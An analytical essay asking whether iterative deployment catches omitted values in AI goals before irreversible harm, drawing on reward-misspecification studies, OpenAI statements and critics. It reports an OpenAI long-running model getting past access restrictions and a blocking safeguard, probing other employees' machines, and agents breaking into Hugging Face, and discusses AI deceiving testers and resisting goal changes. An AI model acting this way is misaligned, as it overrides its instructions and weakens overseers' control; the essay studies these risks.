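# Can iterative deployment catch omitted values before they cause irreversible harm?

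## What an omitted value is, and what iterative deployment is meant to do

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems seldom get the behaviour they want at the first attempt, so many practise iterative deployment. They release a system in steps, watch how people use it, and correct each version using what they learned from the last. This suits faults that users run into and complain about. It is less clear how well it suits an omitted value, which is something people care about that is missing entirely from the goals a system receives from its training or instructions. Because nobody stated the concern and nothing in training tested it, the system does not take it into account.

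One view is that such gaps show up in ordinary use while the stakes are modest, and developers then close them. The opposing view is that they show up only when conditions change greatly, and by then it may be too late or too difficult to correct them.

### Omitted and mis-weighted values

A mis-weighted value is one the system does consider but gives too much or too little weight. In an example from *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021), an assistant must choose a flight for a user, Alice, without knowing how she trades cost against time. The paper treats a goal as a weighted sum of features, θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ and so on, where each f measures something about the outcome and each θ is its weight. The trade-off between two features is the ratio of their weights, θᵢ/θⱼ. An assistant unsure of that ratio can treat all the intermediate ratios as possible and ask Alice before it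 books.

Suppose Alice also cares how much carbon the flight emits, but the list of features doesn't include emissions. The assistant then has no ratio between emissions and the other features to be unsure about, so it has nothing to ask her about them. Mathematically, this is an extreme case of mis-weighting, with the weight at zero, but its practical effects are different. A system that gives emissions a small weight will still avoid a large increase if doing so costs almost nothing, whereas a system that gives them no weight will accept any increase to save Alice a dollar. Fixing the omission also requires a developer to discover the missing term, rather than just increase an existing weight.

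Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested both faults in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, on deliberately faulty rewards, then scored them on the true one. In a simulated epidemic, the agent tightened or relaxed social distancing, and the true reward balanced economic, health and political costs. Giving too little weight to health did no damage, but ignoring political cost did, abruptly, once the models passed a certain size. The larger models imposed restrictions before many people were visibly ill. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the public would have seen little reason to obey the rules. Smaller models trained with the same omission had not found this policy.

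Mis-weighted values can do damage too. Pan and colleagues tested a reward that penalised lane changes too lightly in a traffic simulation, and that alone spoiled the result. In an Atari game, a light penalty on jerky movement did harm once training went on long enough. These are small simulations with weights that the experimenters picked, so they cannot show whether omissions do more damage in general. The epidemic case does show that an omission that is harmless in a weak system can cause damage in a stronger one.

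### A programmer and her assistant

Suppose a developer trains and judges a coding assistant on the time it saves and on users' ratings of the result. A programmer who uses it also wants to remain able to write code without it. The assistant's goals don't include this, so it will write the whole function whenever that is quicker than explaining how to write one.

Some evidence supports the wish. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students worked with an AI assistant and 26 without. The assisted group scored higher on the coding tasks (an average of 0.89, against 0.69) and finished one of them in about half the time. They then did worse on a quiz about the code they had just written, both immediately and later. Right after the session, 85 per cent of the unassisted students could accurately recall a line of their own code, against 48 per cent of the assisted.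 *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, found that people performed better with AI help than they later did alone. Once the help was removed, participants who had asked for it solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. However, participants chose whether to ask, and the weaker ones may have asked more.

In contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI did better on a later test, and that a smaller gain remained after a week. A single study session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added about another quarter of a standard deviation. But the students' own estimates of what they knew did not change. It would be unwise to rely on learners to report a loss in learning if they cannot notice a gain of this size.

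Design seems to matter a good deal. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial with about a thousand school mathematics students in which a plain AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered later unassisted exam scores by 17 per cent. A version of the same tutor that gave hints in place of solutions produced no detectable loss. Fan points out that usage data from deployed assistants capture Y, the immediate output, but not ΔK, the change in what a person can do without the tool. Fan claims only that we could not tell from present measurements whether AI is eroding skills across the population. The programmer's assistant has the same gap in its goals, which include Y but not ΔK.

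### Yudkowsky's example of boredom

The best-known omission in the literature is far more extreme. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, imagines a mind that has every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing repeatedly. He argues that if such a mind controlled the future, it would find a single highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time. Despite the mind's other human values, the result would be close to worthless by human standards.

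Yudkowsky argues that a capable mind need not develop boredom by itself, because variety is useful only up to a point. A system that maximises some quantity will explore its options for as long as exploring is useful and then settle on the best one it has found. On his account, the human appetite for novelty for its own sake is a particular product of evolution, and a mind built by other means would have no reason to share it.

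The example makes strong assumptions. The mind in it can arrange everything, pursues its goals without limit, and leaves nobody outside able to change them. Without these assumptions, the same omission looks almost trivial. If a music service did not account for boredom, it would play its listeners' favourite song over and over, and they would complain the same day.

### Why some concerns never enter the goals

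Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people easily forget to state some preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way, because she has lived with the vase for years without needing to mention it.

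Their remedy was to have the robot infer Alice's preferences from the state of the room. If she has been moving about and the vase is still whole, she has probably been taking care to avoid it. An algorithm using this inference went around the vase without being told to. Shah and colleagues then moved the vase far from any route Alice would have taken, but onto the robot's own route. The intact vase was no longer evidence that she cared about it, because she would have left it intact either way. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot went straight through the vase. (This happened when the robot knew where Alice had started. If it was unsure, it also had to consider routes that passed the vase.) The researchers had put "broken vases" on the robot's list of features by hand, but a truly omitted value may not be on the list at all.

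Human ratings have the same weakness. Suppose a rater's choice between two answers, a and b, depends on the weighted difference between them, the sum of θᵢ(fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(b)) over all features. If a feature has the same value for both answers in every pair the developer shows, its term is always zero, and no number of ratings will reveal its weight. For example, a rater who compares two complete functions can say which is cleaner, but the two don't differ in what the programmer will be able to do next year, so the ratings can't show how much the rater values that.

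A milder kind of silence occurs when people act on a concern but cannot put it into words. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* concedes that no set of rules can codify all human values, and that many of them are tacit. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this matters. They gathered 317 million recorded judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as story votes, paper acceptances and merged code, and divided them into 42 prediction tasks. They compared models given only checkable or written criteria with models trained directly on the texts and judgements. In creative writing and peer review, written criteria missed 34 to 39 per cent of the preference that the models trained directly could predict. Even in mathematics and coding, the gap reached 26 and 28 per cent on some tasks. Putting more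 emphasis on the written criteria also made a model lose more of the unwritten part of the preference.

Spangher and colleagues do not go as far as claiming that the gap is tacit knowledge, and judgements of texts are a small part of what people value. The result is encouraging in one respect, since a model can learn a preference from the choices people make when they exercise it. The far-away vase is a harder case because nobody had ever made a choice that was relevant to it.

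### Proxy objectives, optimisation pressure and large shifts

Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they give the system a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for the full one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses r* for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and r̃ for the proxy used in training. The proxy is faulty whenever it ranks outcomes differently from r*. An omitted value is a term in r* that is missing from r̃, and its absence can make the rankings differ.

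A faulty proxy can serve well for a long time, because proxy scores and real quality tend to rise together early in training. How long that lasts depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely the system searches for a higher score. Pan and colleagues call the range of strategies open to an agent its optimisation power, which grows with model size, training time, finer control over actions and better observations. The programmer's assistant saves time by giving good answers when the pressure is light, but under heavier pressure it may find strategies that save more time, such as taking over the whole task and leaving her nothing to do.

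A large shift is a change in conditions, scale or capability that takes a system far outside the range in which its developer tested and corrected it. Such shifts matter because a proxy's record covers only the range in which somebody has checked it. While the programmer uses her assistant for an hour a day, it may save her time without making her less competent. If the assistant starts writing everything for every programmer in the firm, that earlier experience is only weak evidence that programmers can save time and stay competent.

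### The correction loop

If the proxy will always be incomplete, the obvious response is to keep amending it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyzes the problem mathematically and concludes that, without a full description of what people care about, the incentives of real systems need to stay adjustable. Iterative deployment, which OpenAI has adopted as a principle, is the main way of adjusting them in practice. It depends on a correction loop: release the system, notice a problem, identify its cause, and correct it.

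Iterative deployment can catch an omitted value only if it exposes the system to conditions where that value matters while the possible damage is still small. A month's trial with experienced programmers would be safe enough, but it would provide very little evidence about the system's effect on their competence, because they already have their skills and would lose few of them in a month.

To notice an omitted value, the developer needs a feedback signal, which is any information from use that reaches them, such as ratings, complaints, monitoring or incident reports. Someone has to suffer the loss, recognise it as a loss and have a way to report it. The programmer may discover what she has forgotten only when the assistant is unavailable, and until then the developer's figures show that she is satisfied and finishes her work early.

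To identify the cause, the developer must trace the problem to a concern missing from the system's goals, but other explanations will usually be easier to find. If users report feeling lost in their own code, a developer may reasonably conclude that the code needs more comments, add them, and see complaints fall for a while. This change improves something the system already pursued without adding the missing concern to its goals.

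Finally, correction requires a method for building the concern into the next version, the authority and will to use that method, and a way to replace versions already in use. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its models, adds that people must be able to find and correct a model's flaws before those flaws spread or do harm.

### Three kinds of harm, and the question

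A harm is reversible if a later version of the system can restore what people lost, with a little effort on their part. For example, if a programmer forgets how a library works, she can relearn it in a week of practice with hints from the next version.

Some harms are reversible but very hard to reverse. Say her firm has spent five years hiring people who never learned to work unaided. It could train them, but that would take years, and the firm sets its deadlines on the assumption that staff will use the assistant. This is an example of entrenchment, which is dependence, attachment or power that makes a known fault very hard or impossible to correct.

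An irreversible harm is one that later corrections to the system cannot undo. For example, a hospital's software might fail while the assistant is down, and a patient might die because no one on shift can repair it by hand. Even a faultless next version would not bring the patient back. Anthropic emphasizes such harms when it writes that humanity need not get everything right but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes".

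The same omission can produce all of these, depending on how far it spreads and how long it lasts. If the omitted value is competence, the resulting loss of skill would also make recovery harder because, as Fan points out, societies have recovered from earlier technological upheavals largely by teaching the next generation new skills.

The question about iterative deployment can now be put exactly. For a given omission, does the correction loop complete before the omission causes irreversible harm? Measured from the day of release, the condition is

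T(notice) + T(identify) + T(correct) < T(irreversible harm).

The left-hand side includes the review interval, the time between one opportunity to correct the system and the next. A fault that appears the day after a half-yearly review may go unexamined for six months. A developer can sometimes withdraw a system before understanding what is wrong with it, which increases the right-hand side without completing the loop.

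The condition holds or fails for each omission separately, so a long run of successes with some omissions is little evidence about the rest. With the music service, noticing and correcting the omission takes a few days, and the time available has no obvious limit. With the programmer's competence, noticing alone could take years, and the time available depends on what else comes to rely on her. In Yudkowsky's future, the harm itself is the first unmistakable sign of the omission, so iterative deployment has no time to correct it.

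## The case that use brings omitted values to light in time

Supporters of iterative deployment expect most omissions to come to light early and with little harm, as the one in the music service did. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defended this view repeatedly and explained its general reasoning in a 2025 statement on safety.

### Learning from the current system

OpenAI now regards the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work a person can, as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one by letting people use it, so OpenAI concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". The company used to picture AGI as a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. In that case, developers would learn little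 from earlier systems about the one that mattered, and could only practise for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need.

OpenAI also expects gradual releases to give society time to adapt. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told TIME in 2023 that people could manage increasingly powerful AI if releases were safe and incremental.

The reasoning in OpenAI's statement extends to omitted values, though the statement does not discuss them as a separate problem. Let h(c) be the damage an omission does in a system with capability c. Let n be the smallest damage that people notice and m the smallest that nobody can undo, with n below m. If h rises continuously past both levels, it passes through the range between them, where people notice the damage and can still undo it. A developer who raises capability in steps will land in that range if each step adds less than m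 − n to the damage.

So continuous progress is not enough by itself. Each step must also add little damage, and a small gain in capability may add a lot. In Pan and colleagues' simulated epidemic, for instance, the harm came abruptly as the models grew. The damage must also stay recoverable long enough for the developer to finish the correction loop.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a similar doubt in an interview for Nolan's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025). He said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a good deal from their predecessors, and he did not find the company's argument that the differences are small convincing.

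OpenAI concedes part of this. It says it is cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the idea that present training methods will produce well-behaved systems without special effort. It also calls lessons from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This matters because the case for iterative deployment depends on those lessons carrying over. The company's answer is to vary access as well as capability. It may test a risky model in a secure setting, or release it only to trusted users, so that people gain experience with it before everyone has it.

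### A long-running model, paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, gives a worked example. It describes what happened when the company began to use a new model that can work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI kept its use of the model internal, limited and monitored.

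The model then misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got through. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. To do so, it got past restrictions meant to keep it from outside systems. In another case, it noticed that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them. When a safeguard blocked the attempt, the model found a way around it. It described this openly in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning.

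OpenAI paused access and rebuilt its safeguards. Staff turned the incidents into new evaluations, and they report that progress on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. They also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so they trained it to remember them. The older controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss a bad sequence in which every step looked acceptable. The new monitor follows the whole run and can pause the work and alert the user.

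Before restoring access, OpenAI staff replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention since.

This is a complete correction loop, and the limits on access probably reduced the damage. However, the evidence comes only from OpenAI, which gives no counts of what the safeguards caught or missed. The replay used failures that staff already knew about, so it tested their repairs but not whether they would notice a new kind of failure. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission but couldn't undo the disclosure, because other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The stakes were trivial, since the method was only a better way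 to train a small model.

These were probably not omitted values. In the contest, the model had an explicit instruction about where to post but followed a conflicting one, so it either mis-weighted the value or lost track of it. The gap was in OpenAI's testing, which did not cover such long runs. The attempt to obtain private solutions is less clear, because the company does not mention an instruction against it, but the model carried on after a safeguard had blocked it. An omitted value is harder to notice than a broken rule because nobody has written down a rule for a monitor to check.

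The incidents that the new safeguards missed look more like omissions. In one, the model explored other machines assigned to the same user and tried to reach those of other employees, for no good reason. In another, after some commands got stuck, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. OpenAI mentions no instruction against either action. The second resembles the household robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to. Two incidents can't establish a pattern, and staff did eventually find both, but they were re-examining tasks that had already gone wrong, which is much easier than looking for an unknown omission in ordinary use.

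### Altman's defence at the DealBook Summit

Altman defended iterative deployment at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. Two days earlier, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), Altman called the incident a complete mistake but maintained that iterative deployment is the only known way to make the technology safe, because some risks emerge only when a product comes into contact with the outside world.

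Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported him by describing a debate before the launch of the company's first API, which lets other people's software use a model. The team debated whether to keep its systems away from any contact with reality until they were finished. Brockman said this would be the most frightening world possible, and that he would not want to be responsible for switching on such a system without first trying more controlled versions.

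His comparison is persuasive, but it only shows that some contact with reality is better than none. A system that nobody outside the company had used would still lack every value its developers had failed to think of, and its first wide release would also be its first real test. The comparison doesn't show how much contact is enough, or with whom. A coding assistant could have millions of users for years without anyone checking what those users can still do on their own.

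Altman also appeals to the record so far. In September he told Axios (2026) that things had "gone better than people thought", though he added that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable. He was more guarded at DealBook, where, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, he said it would be "very bad" if developers and the world treated the next four years like the last four. If he is right, the good record supports continuing to learn from use, but it is weak evidence that the same methods will be enough.

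Future deployments may also give developers less to learn from. OpenAI understood the long-running model's behavior partly because the model wrote out what it was doing. Brockman warned at the summit that monitoring this written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their computation without showing it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits, because people will do far more good than bad with it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks*. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he excluded catastrophic risks. This distinction is sensible if people can tell in advance which risks are catastrophic. Omitted values make that difficult, because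 the same omission can first leave a programmer out of practice and eventually leave a hospital unable to repair its own software.

### What models already know about human values

The way developers now build AI gives the optimistic view some independent support. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may already represent most of what people care about, including much that no developer would think to list.

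Earlier writers on AI risk worried about systems without this advantage. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group associated with Yudkowsky, used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it keeps going until the room floods. Soares said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective omitted other things that Mickey values.

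Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that such failures now look less likely. MIRI's researchers had described a problem of value identification, which is to specify a function that rates how good an outcome is by human standards, and they expected it to be hard because human values are complex. Barnett replies that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already close to being such a function. A person could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good or bad, and get a legible answer nearly as reliable as an average human's. GPT-4 also generally did what its users meant, even where their literal words allowed something else, so Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at filling a cauldron.

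This would have helped with the far-away vase in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. A language model would not need evidence from the room, because it has learned from many texts in which people mind when their belongings get broken. It has also learned from texts in which people mind losing a skill or hearing one song all day.

The best-known reply is that a system can know what people value without pursuing it. Soares has said that "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett accepts the distinction and says he is not arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values. He claims that MIRI's researchers once thought both parts were hard, and that the first, knowing what people value, has turned out easier than expected.

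The distinction is crucial for omitted values because knowing about a concern does not make it one of a system's goals. A coding assistant might write an excellent essay on how programmers lose their skills, yet still write the whole function when a programmer asks for one. In a real case, OpenAI's long-running model got round a safeguard even though it could explain that it was doing so.

Knowledge may still make the right motives easier to produce. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that present models must grasp concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early in development, and argues that these concepts are therefore more likely to shape what the models want. By contrast, evolution could not direct our ancestors' motives at genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. The argument seems plausible, but it is unknown how much more likely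 this early understanding makes good motives.

Barnett's critics also object that average human judgement may not be accurate enough for a very capable system. An ordinary assistant chooses among options similar to those people already consider, but a system under heavy optimisation pressure will tend to find outcomes that its value function rates too highly. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgement, and inconsistent with what MIRI's researchers originally wrote. Whichever side is right about the history, the objection has little force against today's ordinary uses and much more after a large shift away from those uses.

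A model's knowledge clearly could help in the correction loop. Before releasing a coding assistant, its developer could ask a model what might go wrong if programmers used the assistant all day. The model would very probably mention loss of skill, so the developer would not have to wait for complaints. But someone must still think to ask, and be willing to act on the answer while users' ratings are excellent.

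### Incomplete contracts

People also have long experience of working with incomplete instructions. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the reward function a designer gives an AI system with a contract between people. Economists and legal scholars have studied how one party, the principal, can get another, the agent, to act on its behalf. Contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete because they cannot specify the right behaviour in every contingency. The reward function has the same defect, because it differs from what the designer, the users and other affected people value.

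Contracts with gaps work well enough most of the time. A firm might hire a contractor to write its payroll software under a contract that doesn't specify whether the firm's own staff should be able to maintain it, then find six months later that they can't. The firm can complain and renegotiate, or refuse to hire the contractor again. If the dispute reaches court, a judge may add a missing term based on what is customary in the trade. On the optimistic view, iterative deployment works the same way for AI. Each release exposes some omitted values, and developers add them in the next version.

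But a good contractor would have filled this gap before the client complained. She would know that clients usually want to maintain their own software, so she would write clear documentation or at least ask. People can leave so much out of their contracts partly because the other party brings this understanding to the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar lesson, but they don't take it as proof that AI systems will do the same. They propose research on building AI that can replicate how people connect a particular contract to the wider structure that supports it.

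Later language models already have some of that understanding, which strengthens the analogy. An assistant that knows what clients usually want, and acts on it, could fill many gaps before they cause harm. If it knows but doesn't act, only the slower remedies are left, and these depend on the injured party recognising the loss and still having an alternative. The payroll client can tell that its staff are stuck, but a programmer who has slowly lost her skills may not notice until she depends too much on the assistant to stop using it. Compensation can cover the firm's cost of rewriting its software, but it can't reverse the death of the hospital's patient.

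### Brundage's objection about the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the company's 2025 statement but disputed its history of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the full model, citing concerns about malicious use, then released it in parts over several months. The 2025 statement presents this as the outsized caution of people who expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Nolan reports that Brundage, who took part in the discussions, said on X that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was entirely in keeping with iterative deployment, and that none of its caution was based on expecting a sudden leap.

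He worried about the lesson readers might draw. He felt the statement set up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify delay. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

His objection applies especially to omitted values. Evidence of imminent danger usually comes from a test that somebody designed or a harm that somebody recognised, and an omitted value may have led to neither. If a developer releases a system whenever there is no strong evidence against doing so, a system with that kind of undetected omission will pass every time, even though the lack of evidence could mean only that nobody looked for the problem.

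OpenAI could fairly reply that its statement does not explicitly set that standard. In it, OpenAI says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and commits to working on some dangers that are not yet causing harm. Its handling of the long-running model fits this, because it paused use and made repairs before giving more people access. Delay also postpones whatever benefits a system would bring, and nobody can find the faults that only use reveals until somebody uses it. Many academic researchers thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2.

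Still, a commitment to act early on a risk helps only once somebody has thought of the risk. Brundage's own example suggests a better arrangement, in which the developer releases in parts and must justify each expansion of access with what it learned from the previous one. He and OpenAI both favour iterative deployment and disagree mainly over how much a developer should have to show before the next step. OpenAI's leaders have since moved somewhat closer to his position. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, Altman and Brockman now argue that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate at each threshold of capability. They did not propose anyone to enforce this, and a company can prove its safeguards adequate only against the failures it has thought of.

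## The case that omitted values appear only under large shifts

Critics of iterative deployment worry most about omissions that nobody would have reason to suspect from ordinary use. Most of these critics write about misalignment in general, meaning any gap between what an AI system pursues and what people want. Their argument has four steps when applied to omitted values.

### The argument in four steps

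1. An omitted value costs little while ordinary conditions protect it.
2. Stronger optimisation or a new capability can remove that protection.
3. The first clear sign of the omission therefore comes with the large shift that removes the protection.
4. By then, correction may be impossible.

The protection in the first step can take many forms. Alice's vase was safe as long as it was off the household robot's route. In the simulated epidemic, the smaller models did no political damage because they had not found the policy that caused it. A coding assistant's mistakes may protect a programmer's competence, since she stays in practice by fixing them.

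For the second step, MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that many goals are safe in a weak system but dangerous when a much more capable one pursues them to the limit. It compares AI training with human evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food that led them to good nutrition until technology gave them junk food. MIRI uses the example to show that training can instil a stand-in for the intended goal. The example also shows how scarcity can make up for a missing value, because while sugar was scarce, people could stay healthy without any separate wish to limit it.

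However, junk food also shows a weakness in the third step, because its harm built up gradually and people noticed. The third step follows from the first two only if the protection disappears so suddenly that the damage jumps from unnoticeable to irreversible, or if it disappears gradually and nobody recognises the damage before it becomes irreversible. We would need experiments to learn how often small changes give an earlier warning.

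On the fourth step, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described on the podcast AXRP (2021) how people might lose the ability to reverse a change. In his scenario, they have built a collective AI system much more powerful than themselves and have no alternative to it. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world" is by then an AI that does not want the change reversed, and the system could stop anyone who tried.

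### Problems that testing leaves hidden

John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is mainly about damage that nobody recognises. Wentworth argues that if iterative design works for AI, people will probably survive, so improving the odds means studying the cases where it fails. Sudden jumps in capability and systems that behave well to deceive their developers were already familiar as possible causes of failure. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic causes lead to failure more reliably, and he illustrates them with stories.

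In one example, a software executive who wants fewer errors pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers respond by making the software fail silently. The dashboard improves, but customers run into as many errors as before, and probably more over time, because nobody is finding the faults. This can happen even if the developers don't intend it, because changes that hide errors will accumulate if the company rewards them.

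Wentworth believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does the same to AI. In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce what they judge favourably. This removes some faults the judges see, but it also favours behaviour whose faults they regularly overlook. Wentworth calls RLHF the only alignment scheme he knows of that makes problems less visible. For example, a well-meaning developer might train a coding assistant until users stopped complaining about confusing code. That training could reward reassuring comments as readily as better teaching.

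One objection is that organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that such problems often become public only after a disaster, and that people have survived them because wiping out the species was hard with twentieth-century capabilities. A commenter on the essay argues instead that badly run companies lose customers and bad governments lose elections, so an organisation usually collapses before its hidden problems threaten everyone else, and its members join healthier ones. Another commenter doubts that this would protect people from an AI system with a single set of goals, because such a system has no individual members who can leave. Competition between AI companies might still protect some values, but only those whose loss drives customers away.

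Wentworth's story of the fusion generator is closer to a true omission. He imagines asking GPT-N, a future language model, to design a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. It works, so he shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. He never thinks to ask whether somebody could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but his original request didn't call for that information. By the time somebody works out how to make the bomb, the plans are everywhere.

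The generator passes every test because the tests only check whether it produces power. Repeating them would not reveal the danger, and some harms, like those of leaded petrol, appear only after decades of wide use. But the story assumes a model that answers only the question its user asks. As Barnett observed of GPT-4, language models generally do what people mean, and someone who wants a household generator does not want a bomb. A model that acted on that understanding would warn the user without being asked.

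Wentworth's story of a medieval lord is about whether people could rely on such a warning. The lord is at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. He sees his enemy run water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone, which looks like a harmless ritual. One AI adviser tells him the powder will explode. Another tells him the ceremony lets his enemy see from afar, perhaps to find holes in his defences. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, or to judge a debate between them. He could follow the recipe himself, but he would be mixing a possible explosive on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust.

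The lord could settle the matter safely by trying a pinch of the powder, but he would have to know that a pinch is safe. Developers can check many warnings more easily. To check a model's warning that programmers are losing their skills, a developer can ask some of them to work without the model for a day and see how they do. The lord's difficulty is more serious for warnings about conditions that nobody can yet reproduce on a small scale.

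Consulting human experts doesn't fully avoid the problem, because people outside a field have trouble telling its good practitioners from its bad ones. Wentworth adds in the comments that a developer may not get to learn from bad advice, because acting even once on malicious advice from an AI could permanently prevent the developer from correcting later mistakes.

### What trial and error cannot settle

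Wentworth's last reason comes from *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). *What failure looks like* describes a slow AI catastrophe, in which machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they can't. Christiano thinks catastrophe will probably not begin with a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly seizes power.

Christiano gives the example of a voter, Bob, who is deciding whether to support a candidate. An adviser who only wants Bob's vote can use trial and error, testing messages on voters and keeping the ones that work. But he argues that trial and error doesn't work for an adviser who wants to help Bob figure out whether the candidate would help create the kind of society Bob wants. The effects of an election take years to appear and are hard to separate from the effects of everything else. Bob's satisfaction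 with the advice isn't a reliable guide either, because skilful persuasion could leave him just as satisfied.

The correction loop has the same limitation. Developers notice problems by comparing what happened with what somebody wanted, so the comparison leaves out any value nobody has thought of. Wentworth observes that in most engineering, people have a fairly good idea of what they want, whereas in alignment, working that out is a central part of the problem.

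But this seems too strong as a general claim about omitted values. People often discover that they want something by losing it, as the music service's listeners would if they heard the same song all day. They can learn from the loss because they remember what they had. Learning this way is much harder for people who never had it, such as programmers who have always worked with an assistant, or for people whose judgement the system has shaped.

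In the comments on his post, Christiano explains how a failure of this kind could go unnoticed. He thinks developers can probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to choose actions that should lead to videos people rate as acceptable. He expects those videos would still look fine by the time things had gone badly wrong. People would have to understand facts too complicated for them to recognise the deeper problem.

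Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that this halfway state would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and together they would largely reverse harms such as manipulation by systems that maximise clicks. If people had already lost the power to reverse such harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control. The first possibility is encouraging for omitted values, because a system that already pursues most of what people want could help them find the rest, but people would still need to be able to act on what they find.

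Christiano is more hopeful than the post suggests. In the same discussion, he said that in his median outcome, people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### A test that nobody can repeat

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that correction will become impossible at a particular point. In a passage Steven Adler quotes in his review of the book, they divide AI development into Before and After. Before, an AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or capable enough to resist changes to its goals. After, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only Before, but those ideas have to work After, on the first try.

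MIRI argues that a sufficiently capable AI would try to prevent people from replacing its goal, because it would usually achieve less of that goal if they succeeded. Adding an omitted value means changing the AI's goals, so an omission that lasted until After could become permanent.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the weakness of earlier tests in an online supplement, which a commenter reproduces under *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or deny him the job. He can't order the army to intimidate parliament, so you learn little about whether he would if he could.

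Bob might be behaving well only to get the real job. MIRI expects a superintelligence to use the same strategy, since even people of modest intelligence can manage it. But the test can miss an omitted value even if Bob is sincere. If he has never cared about the independence of parliament, running a town with no parliament will not reveal that.

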